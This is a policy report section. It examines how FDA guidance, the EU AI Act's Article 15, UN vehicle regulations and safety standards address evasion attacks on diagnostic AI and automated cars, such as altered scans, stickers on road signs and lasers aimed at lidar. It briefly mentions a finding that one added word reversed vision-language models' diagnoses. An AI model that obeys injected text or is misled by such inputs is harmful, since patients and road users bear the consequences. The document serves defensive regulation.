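These duties address ordinary software flaws better than evasion attacks. A list of components helps a hospital check a device for programs with known flaws, but a model's weakness to pixel attacks lies in its trained parameters, which the list doesn't describe. A patch can replace a faulty program without changing any diagnosis, but adversarial training changes the model's answers for ordinary patients. The manufacturer may therefore have to show the FDA again that the device works.

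The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives manufacturers cybersecurity advice on device design, labelling and the documents to include in an application. It replaced a June 2025 version in February 2026, but little changed. Al-Faruque's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (2026) reports that the FDA replaced references to its old quality-system regulation with references to the new one. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) notes that the agency used a procedure meant for minor changes and clarifications.

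The guidance is final, but its recommendations are not binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026). A manufacturer can meet the law in another way, but it needs some confidence in its approach because reviewers measure applications against the guidance, as Blue Goat Cyber explains.

A separate FDA draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), lists model evasion as an example of a threat. The draft's other examples include data poisoning, model theft and data leakage, according to Hunton's summary, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025).

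The FDA labels the draft "Not for implementation". The agency's second-tier list, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, includes the final version among the documents it will publish if resources permit. The draft was still not final at the start of October 2026, when the FDA made it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

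Taylor reports that the FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked how it should assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The guidance would be a natural place to address prompt injection, since adding a single word reversed nearly all the diagnoses of the vision-language models that Güler and colleagues tested.

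### What reviewers ask applicants

CR515:2025, a report by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), gives manufacturers more detailed advice on the security of devices that use machine learning. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes it in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. The FDA has recognised CR515, which supplements SW96, AAMI's standard for managing security risks. CR515 lists 15 types of threat, including adversarial evasion and an attack that changes the model's prediction rather than its input. Manufacturers should work out how each threat could harm patients and choose protections for each stage of the device's life.

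The law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's questions about the security of AI devices, including some that can't connect to the internet, such as one with a single USB port. Asking about offline devices makes sense for evasion, because an altered scan can arrive on a disc. However, the firm's examples concern data management, poisoning and access to personal data, not evasion. Its account is based on its clients' experience, not a count of FDA questions.

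The firm advises applicants to submit a risk management report, a threat model that covers attacks on AI, descriptions of how security works in particular uses of the device, and the results of fuzz and penetration testing. It also advises them to describe how they prevent data leaks.

Fuzz testing feeds software random or malformed inputs to see whether it fails. It is a poor test for evasion because random changes to an image do far less harm than calculated ones. Penetration testers try to break into the system, and they will find weaknesses to evasion only if they also attack the model, for example with AutoAttack. A manufacturer could therefore submit all these documents without measuring robust accuracy.

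According to Hogan Lovells, the FDA also recommends specific protections, but several have little to do with evasion. Hashes of the training data help detect poisoning. Differential privacy protects confidentiality by adding randomness during training so that a model reveals little about any one patient.

The recommendations most relevant to evasion are adversarial training, input verification and anomaly detection. All three can affect ordinary patients, by lowering accuracy on unaltered inputs or causing false alarms. Because adversarial training is only a recommendation, a manufacturer can decline to use it and explain that it would cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevents.

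### Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. Diagnostic AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an independent organisation to assess it. These organisations, called notified bodies, are mostly private companies that national authorities have approved to check products.

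Article 15 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems that achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that perform consistently throughout their life. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which could include a badly exposed scan. It must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

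The manufacturer's technical measures against attacks must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion. Unlike the FDA's draft, these requirements will be binding once they apply.

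*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares these legal terms with the ones machine-learning researchers use. Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidental changes and attacks. Article 15 uses it for resistance to accidental errors and faults, and treats resistance to attacks as part of cybersecurity. A manufacturer that shows only that its model copes with blur and noise has therefore not addressed evasion attacks.

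Other terms in Article 15 are more open to dispute. The robust tissue-slide model of Mouton and colleagues did better than the standard one on degraded images but worse on clean ones. Taken literally, "as resilient as possible" means the manufacturer should choose the robust model. But the manufacturer must also provide an appropriate level of accuracy, and Article 15 contains no rule for choosing between resilience and accuracy.

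"Unauthorised third parties" is also unclear. It plainly covers an intruder who alters a scan in a hospital's archive, but it may not cover a dermatologist who alters a patient's photograph to justify an unnecessary operation, since the dermatologist could be an authorised user of the software. Finlayson and colleagues thought people like this dermatologist were the most likely attackers, so a narrow reading would leave out the case that worried them most.

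Manufacturers also choose how to measure their systems, since Article 9 requires them to test against metrics and thresholds that they have set in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and, under Article 13, the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer has tested. Hospitals should therefore receive some information about resistance to attacks, but it may be hard to interpret because measured resistance depends heavily on the attack used.

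Technical standards could make such figures comparable. The European Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. If a manufacturer follows an official European standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard that specified the attacks, budgets and test images would clarify Article 15 more than another general definition of robustness.

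### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament approved changes to the AI Act in June 2026. Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes them as simplification measures that keep the law's main provisions. The changes became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Medical devices stay under the high-risk rules, but those rules will apply a year later than planned.

| Date | Event |
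|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duplicated requirements it will limit |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing device assessors to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start to apply to AI in medical devices |

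The European Union also tried to reduce duplicated work. A notified body will check the AI requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment, and can apply once to be authorised under both laws. Small and medium-sized companies can submit simplified technical documentation.

The most important change for evasion attacks gives the Commission a new power to limit requirements, including those in Article 15. It can use this power only where device law already provides equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection doesn't fall.

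Whether Article 15 passes that test is debatable. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, manage information security risks and specify security measures such as protection against unauthorised access. Those duties could be read to cover evasion attacks, but the regulation doesn't name them, and protection against unauthorised access doesn't stop an authorised user from submitting an altered image. The Commission could reasonably drop the requirement for a second risk management report on the same device, but dropping the duty on evasion would be harder to justify.

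AI systems that meet certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Makers of medical devices probably can't benefit from this, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products that the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers.

### The dispute over medical devices

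Manufacturers object that one product must satisfy both device law and the AI Act. Device law already requires a quality system, a risk analysis, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale, and the AI Act has its own version of several of these. A longer assessment costs money and can delay a useful device. *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that speakers at the society's conference in Barcelona asked for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products.

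A separate reform could go much further than the 2026 amendment. Trevino recounts in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the Commission proposed it on 16 December 2025. The proposal would change the MDR and the matching regulation for laboratory tests, and would move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's product list that contains vehicles, where Article 15 doesn't apply directly. The Commission could still write similar requirements into device law.

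The proposal would also relax the classification of some devices. Under the AI Act, AI in a device is high-risk only if the device needs an independent assessment. Software that moved to a class without one could therefore no longer be subject to Article 15, even if medical devices kept their current place in the Act.

TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, opposes the change. In September 2026, it warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform would take a whole sector out of the AI Act. On 3 December, the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband responded that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The Parliament and the member states'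 governments must agree on a final text before the law changes.

TÜV-Verband has a commercial interest because testing organisations earn money from assessments, but its argument still has merit for evasion attacks. Manufacturers are right that a second set of paperwork may add little safety, yet Article 15 contains a specific duty that device law lacks. If lawmakers move medical devices, they could copy that duty into the MDR so that patients keep the protection while manufacturers deal with one law.

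### Evidence a manufacturer can offer

Without a required score, a manufacturer has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. A useful explanation would start by identifying who could alter an image, how they could get access and which wrong diagnosis would do the most harm, and could then combine several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it helps to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
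| Sensitivity and specificity of the standard and robust versions on the same patients | How many ordinary diagnoses get worse | A small loss is hard to detect without many patients |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack and an adaptive attack, with the budget stated | Resistance to small digital changes | A better attack could succeed |
| Certified accuracy | A guarantee within a stated limit | The limit excludes forged tumours and added text |
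| Signed scans and controls on access | Fewer chances to alter an image unnoticed | They miss changes made before the scanner signs the image |
| Trials in which doctors see wrong answers from the model | How often human review catches an error | Results may differ in a busy clinic |

The number of patients limits what a manufacturer can prove about clean accuracy. Suppose a model detects cancer in 90% of 400 patients who have it. The 95% margin of error is about three percentage points, so comparing two models on separate groups of this size could easily miss a real loss of two points. Testing both models on the same scans and comparing them case by case usually gives a more precise estimate.

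Attack tests have a similar limit. If an attack fails on all 300 scans in a random sample, its true success rate is probably below 1%, but that figure applies only to the attack tested.

Protections outside the model can be easier to justify than adversarial training. Suppose attackers alter 10 tissue slides in 100,000 and digital signatures expose nine of them. The signatures would prevent about nine wrong diagnoses without changing the model's accuracy on ordinary slides. The robust tissue model in the earlier calculation would prevent about six but make about 12,500 extra mistakes on ordinary slides. The figure of nine is an assumption, and a manufacturer would have to show that hospitals check signatures and reject unsigned images.

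American law also indirectly limits how much clean accuracy a manufacturer can give up for robustness. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. A manufacturer would struggle to show this for a robust model that misses many more cancers than the existing device. The acceptable loss therefore depends on the device and its use.

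### What hospitals have to do

Manufacturers don't control a hospital's image archive or network, so hospitals have their own security duties. In the United States, the security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals to protect electronic patient data from improper alteration as well as disclosure. That duty covers scans, but the rule doesn't specifically require scanners to digitally sign images.

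In the European Union, hospitals that use high-risk AI will have to follow the manufacturer's instructions, assign competent staff to supervise the system and monitor how it works. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If a log records only the model's answers, the hospital also needs the original image or a signed hash of it to detect an altered scan.

Hospitals must also help staff understand the AI they use, but since the European Union softened this duty in 2026, they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Training is useful, but Zhou and colleagues found with breast-imaging specialists that it is a weak defence against forged images.

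A hospital can ask for more than the law requires when it buys a device. The FDA publishes summaries of many devices it clears through the 510(k) process, but its rules don't require manufacturers to include accuracy under attack. The hospital could ask for accuracy on clean and attacked images, which attacks were used, how much they could change each image, and whether the testers knew how the defence worked. It could also require the manufacturer to report any loss of sensitivity or specificity before installing an update meant to make the model more robust.

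## What vehicle regulators and safety engineers require

The EU AI Act applies to vehicles only indirectly, so a carmaker's duties come from vehicle law. Much of that law starts with WP.29, a UN forum in Geneva whose rules the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and many other countries apply.

The most relevant rules are UN Regulation No. 155, which covers the cybersecurity of nearly all road vehicles, and two on automated driving that WP.29 adopted in June 2026.

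### Regulation 155 and type approval

In countries that use type approval, an authority must approve each vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. Under EUR-Lex's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the authority examines the manufacturer before it examines the vehicle.

The company needs a cybersecurity management system, a set of processes for finding, rating, reducing and monitoring risks. These processes must cover development, production and the years after production ends when the vehicle is still driven. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

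For each vehicle type, the manufacturer has to carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, put proportionate protections in place and test them. The approval authority checks the documents and tests some of the protections on a real vehicle. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer has ignored a threat on the regulation's list or hasn't tested enough. The authority's tests focus on the risks that the assessment rates as high, so it is less likely to test how the car responds to signs with stickers on them if the manufacturer has rated that risk as low.

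After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. The vehicle must also store data that investigators can use to analyse an attack. The regulation doesn't specify that this data must include camera images, and without them an attack using a sticker on a road sign would be hard to reconstruct. A log of the car's internal messages would look normal, since the camera would have photographed the sign correctly.

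According to *UN R155 compliance*, by the security company VicOne, these duties apply to all new vehicles in the European Union from July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain from June 2026.

### Whether a sticker counts as a cyber threat

Annex 5 of Regulation 155 lists dozens of threats, with protections for each. Most concern servers, wireless messages, software updates and physical ports. The list doesn't mention altered road signs or machine learning, but several entries cover similar threats.

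| Threat in the annex | What it could cover | Protection in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | A laser aimed at a lidar | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| Manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example with a magnet near a gearbox sensor | A laser, a scratched lens cover or a heat lamp | Measures against unauthorised access |
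| Spoofed messages, such as false satellite positioning signals | False position data, but hardly a road sign | Checks that messages are authentic |
| Theft of the vehicle's software | Copying a perception model to compute an attack on it | Access control |
| Unauthorised changes to the vehicle's software | Tampering with a model's parameters, which is not evasion | Access control |

A laser that removes lidar points fits the annex well because it interferes with a sensor, and the magnet example shows that an attack can count even if the attacker never touches the car's software. The suggested protections are poorly suited to this attack, since someone with a laser at the roadside doesn't need access to anything. If a listed protection is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer still has to find another one that works.

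It is less clear whether the regulation covers stickers on road signs. It defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker touches no component. A manufacturer could argue that the sign is a road maintenance problem. But the definition covers the vehicle's functions as well as the vehicle, and the risk assessment must include "any other relevant risk" beyond those listed. Someone who computes a pattern to make the car's software misread a sign is deliberately exploiting a weakness in that software. The broader reading seems better, but an approval authority could accept an assessment that leaves stickers out.

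WP.29 could settle the question by adding one line to the annex, whose examples it has revised before. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a site that tracks vehicle rules, all 35 countries and other parties present voted for clearer examples of spoofing, and the change took effect in January 2024.

The annex in the EUR-Lex text suggests comparing data from different sources to counter attacks on sensors, in an entry on people who tamper with a vehicle's monitoring data. This could help against some evasion attacks, such as jamming a lidar, but would do little against an altered speed-limit sign.

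### The 2026 rules on automated driving

WP.29 adopted its rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026, in two versions with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, and they will recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes global technical regulations as non-binding templates that each country can choose to put into its own law.

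Regulation 185 does not yet apply. UN News (2026) expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the binding version will take longer. The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of it on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

The rules cover systems that do all of the driving, at least in some conditions, such as on a motorway. They don't cover driver assistance, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A car that only shows the driver a speed limit, like those in the commercial sign-recognition tests, therefore falls outside the rules but still needs approval under Regulation 155.

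According to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), a manufacturer needs a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and real driving. After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles, report safety problems and fit each vehicle with a data recorder.

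Neither Gardner nor Inside Global Tech lists altered signs or deceived sensors among the requirements, though Inside Global Tech mentions a general duty to build in cybersecurity. The security company AUTOCRYPT writes in *The UN GTR for ADS* that the new rules stay consistent with Regulation 155. If so, the doubt about stickers under Regulation 155 also applies to the new rules.

The general safety standard may cover evasion attacks better than the cybersecurity duty does. An automated car has to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Such a driver can read a speed limit sign with a few stickers on it, and can see a pedestrian even when someone points an infrared laser at the car. A car that fails in either situation has done worse than that driver would have.

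But a manufacturer might apply the standard to the average of all its driving. Suppose careful human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over a given distance and an automated fleet has 90. Attackers could cause ten more crashes without making the fleet's record worse than the human one. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, complained in February that the draft didn't define the human baseline or explain how to prove that a vehicle meets it.

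Official guidance could answer such questions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft, which was due before a UN working party in September, that advises manufacturers on what evidence to supply. An earlier proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would require manufacturers to report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit, not only cases where an attacker has compromised one. That wording could more easily be read to cover a sticker, but it still focuses on the car's computers rather than the street.

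### What European vehicle law adds

The AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply directly to medical devices and the other products listed in Section A of Annex I. Section B lists vehicles, aircraft and trains, which already had their own detailed approval systems. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to AI in Section B products, and those articles mostly amend other laws.

The amendments to vehicle law require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account when it writes detailed rules on AI used as a safety component. Article 15 therefore does not apply to carmakers directly. They have an equivalent duty only if the Commission writes one into vehicle law, and the Commission could write a weaker version because it only has to take Article 15 into account.

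This arrangement spares carmakers a second assessment of the same vehicle, but the AI Act's one explicit reference to inputs designed to fool a model doesn't apply to cars until it is added to vehicle regulations.

The European Union has made Regulation 155 compulsory and has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Those rules, published on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in relevant scenarios throughout its life. They predate the AI Act by two years, so they were not a response to its Article 15. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring the new UN regulation into its approval system, which would give the Commission a chance to add a requirement on evasion attacks.

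### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and don't need approval before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and demand a recall later. According to Inside Global Tech, no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving was in force in May 2026.

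The UN vote in June didn't create a national requirement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of a global technical regulation. A country that decides it can't do so has to tell WP.29 why.

The American process could be difficult. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the UN vote but pointed out that US federal standards must be objective and measurable, so that a company can tell whether its car complies. It objected to the draft's absolute rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause collisions", because sensors can be obscured, other people behave unpredictably and a car needs distance to stop. The Alliance would prefer a ban on unreasonable risk. For evasion attacks, the question would then be whether a manufacturer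 could reasonably have left a known weakness in place.

NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) is more explicit about evasion than Regulation 155. In it, the agency asks manufacturers to consider altered road signs, jammed or spoofed lidar, blinded cameras and inputs that trigger false detections in machine learning. The guidance is voluntary, but a manufacturer that ignored it would find it harder to claim later that nobody could have foreseen such an attack.

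NHTSA also collects reports of incidents involving automated vehicles and cars with Level 2 assistance, which steer and control their speed under a driver's constant supervision. In 2026, NHTSA asked for permission to continue collecting these reports in a shorter form focused on safety-critical information. The reports can reveal a pattern of crashes at one junction, but may not show whether an attacker caused them.

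In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system to authorise self-driving vehicles, license their operators and supervise them on the road. Its benchmark is also a careful and competent human driver. Much of the detail depends on secondary legislation, which Gardner reports was still to come in July 2026. Gardner expects the technical requirements to follow the UN rules, so British law will probably have the same requirements on deceived sensors, if any.

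China's compulsory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. China is also preparing a national rule on automated driving. Its delegate told a UN meeting in January that the rule would build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Those provisions could include specific tests on altered signs, but the delegate is not reported to have mentioned them.

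### One altered sign and four engineering standards

Laws like these leave most of the engineering to technical standards. The relevant standards cover different causes of failure, and an altered sign doesn't clearly belong under any one of them.

Suppose someone puts stickers on a 30 km/h sign and an automated car reads it as 80. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 10 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 52 metres from 80.

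ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers deliberate attacks, and VicOne says manufacturers widely use it to meet Regulation 155. Engineers list what needs protecting, work out how someone could attack it, and rate each attack by its feasibility and the harm it would do. Then they reduce the risk or accept it. They could miss the stickers if they analyze only the car's computers and connections and leave out the sign. Or they could include the sign but underrate the attack's feasibility because published attacks mostly failed on commercial cars. Those tests tried to hide signs, whereas a car that remembers signs may need to misread this one only once for the attack to work.

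ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction or an attack, such as a camera that can't read a sign against a low sun. Engineers test the conditions known to trigger such failures and search for others. The standard covers dirt, fading and ordinary graffiti but leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity engineers. A team could therefore test hundreds of dirty signs without testing a sticker computed to fool the system, and good results on the dirty signs would be weak evidence that the system can resist such stickers.

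ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It helps engineers turn safety requirements for the car into requirements for a model and its training data, and these can include robustness. But engineers can only write requirements for hazards they have identified. If the security team left road signs out of its analysis and the ISO 21448 team considered only natural damage, the sign classifier may have to withstand blur and dirt but not an attack.

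UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists subjects that the safety case must address, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance and leaves detailed security methods to other standards. Under UL 4600, an independent assessor has the best chance of catching a failure to test for stickers on signs, by asking for evidence that a car won't speed up after misreading a sign. But an assessor who sees a completed security analysis and completed sign tests might assume that one of them covered stickers.

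Carmakers could close the gap by starting from the hazard, such as a car doing 80 where the limit is 30, and making one team responsible for it whatever the cause. Stickers, graffiti and an outdated map can all produce the same mistake, and some protections work against all three. The car can compare the sign with its map, wait for a second sign before accepting a large increase, and never drive faster than it can stop within the distance it can see. These protections don't lower the classifier's clean accuracy. The car will sometimes drive too slowly after the limit has gone up. This is annoying and can provoke risky overtaking, but it is usually less dangerous than driving too fast.

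### What developers publish

Developers of automated vehicles have published outlines of their safety cases, but these contain little about deliberate deception. In 2021 Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, released a framework of claims it intends to prove, including that the vehicle is acceptably safe during foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. That claim could cover an altered sign, but the framework doesn't include the test results behind its claims.

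*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo argues that its cars are safe. A later Waymo paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), includes cybersecurity among the criteria for approving new software. Both papers explain how the company reaches a decision, but neither gives figures that would let an outsider judge how well its cars resist a projected pattern or a laser aimed at their lidar.

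Some of this secrecy is justified because a list of attacks that work would help attackers. A company could still publish which kinds of attack it tested, at what speeds and distances, and how often the car did something dangerous, while keeping the attack patterns private. Regulation 155 lets a manufacturer keep sensitive material in its own files as long as officials can inspect it, so an approval authority could ask for these results now, even if the company doesn't publish them.

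### Why there is no required score

Regulation 155 requires "appropriate and sufficient" testing but sets no level of robust accuracy. The new UN rules don't appear to set one either. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as relying on a safety case instead of a single performance figure. WP.29's session report, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, makes a similar point about strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

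European law requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the speed limit. The approval rules include a road test of how reliably the car determines that limit. The signs on the route are ordinary, so the result is closer to clean accuracy than to robust accuracy.

An approval authority could require more without waiting for a new law. Under Regulation 155, authorities must tell one another which methods and minimum performance levels they use, and they can challenge each other's choices. If one authority required cars to pass a test with altered signs, the others would learn of the test and could adopt it.

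A fixed test would also suit the American demand for objective standards. NHTSA could specify a set of altered signs, the speeds and distances, and the share of them that a car must handle safely. But manufacturers would train their systems on those signs, and such training can give narrow protection, as Wu, Guo and colleagues found with stop-sign patches. The tester would need to keep changing the attacks, which would make results from different years harder to compare.

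A score for the whole vehicle would be more useful than one for the sign classifier alone. It could measure how often the vehicle speeds, brakes needlessly or hits something, both with and without an attack. Both matter equally, because a manufacturer tested only under attack could pass by installing a model that resists stickers on signs but misses more pedestrians.
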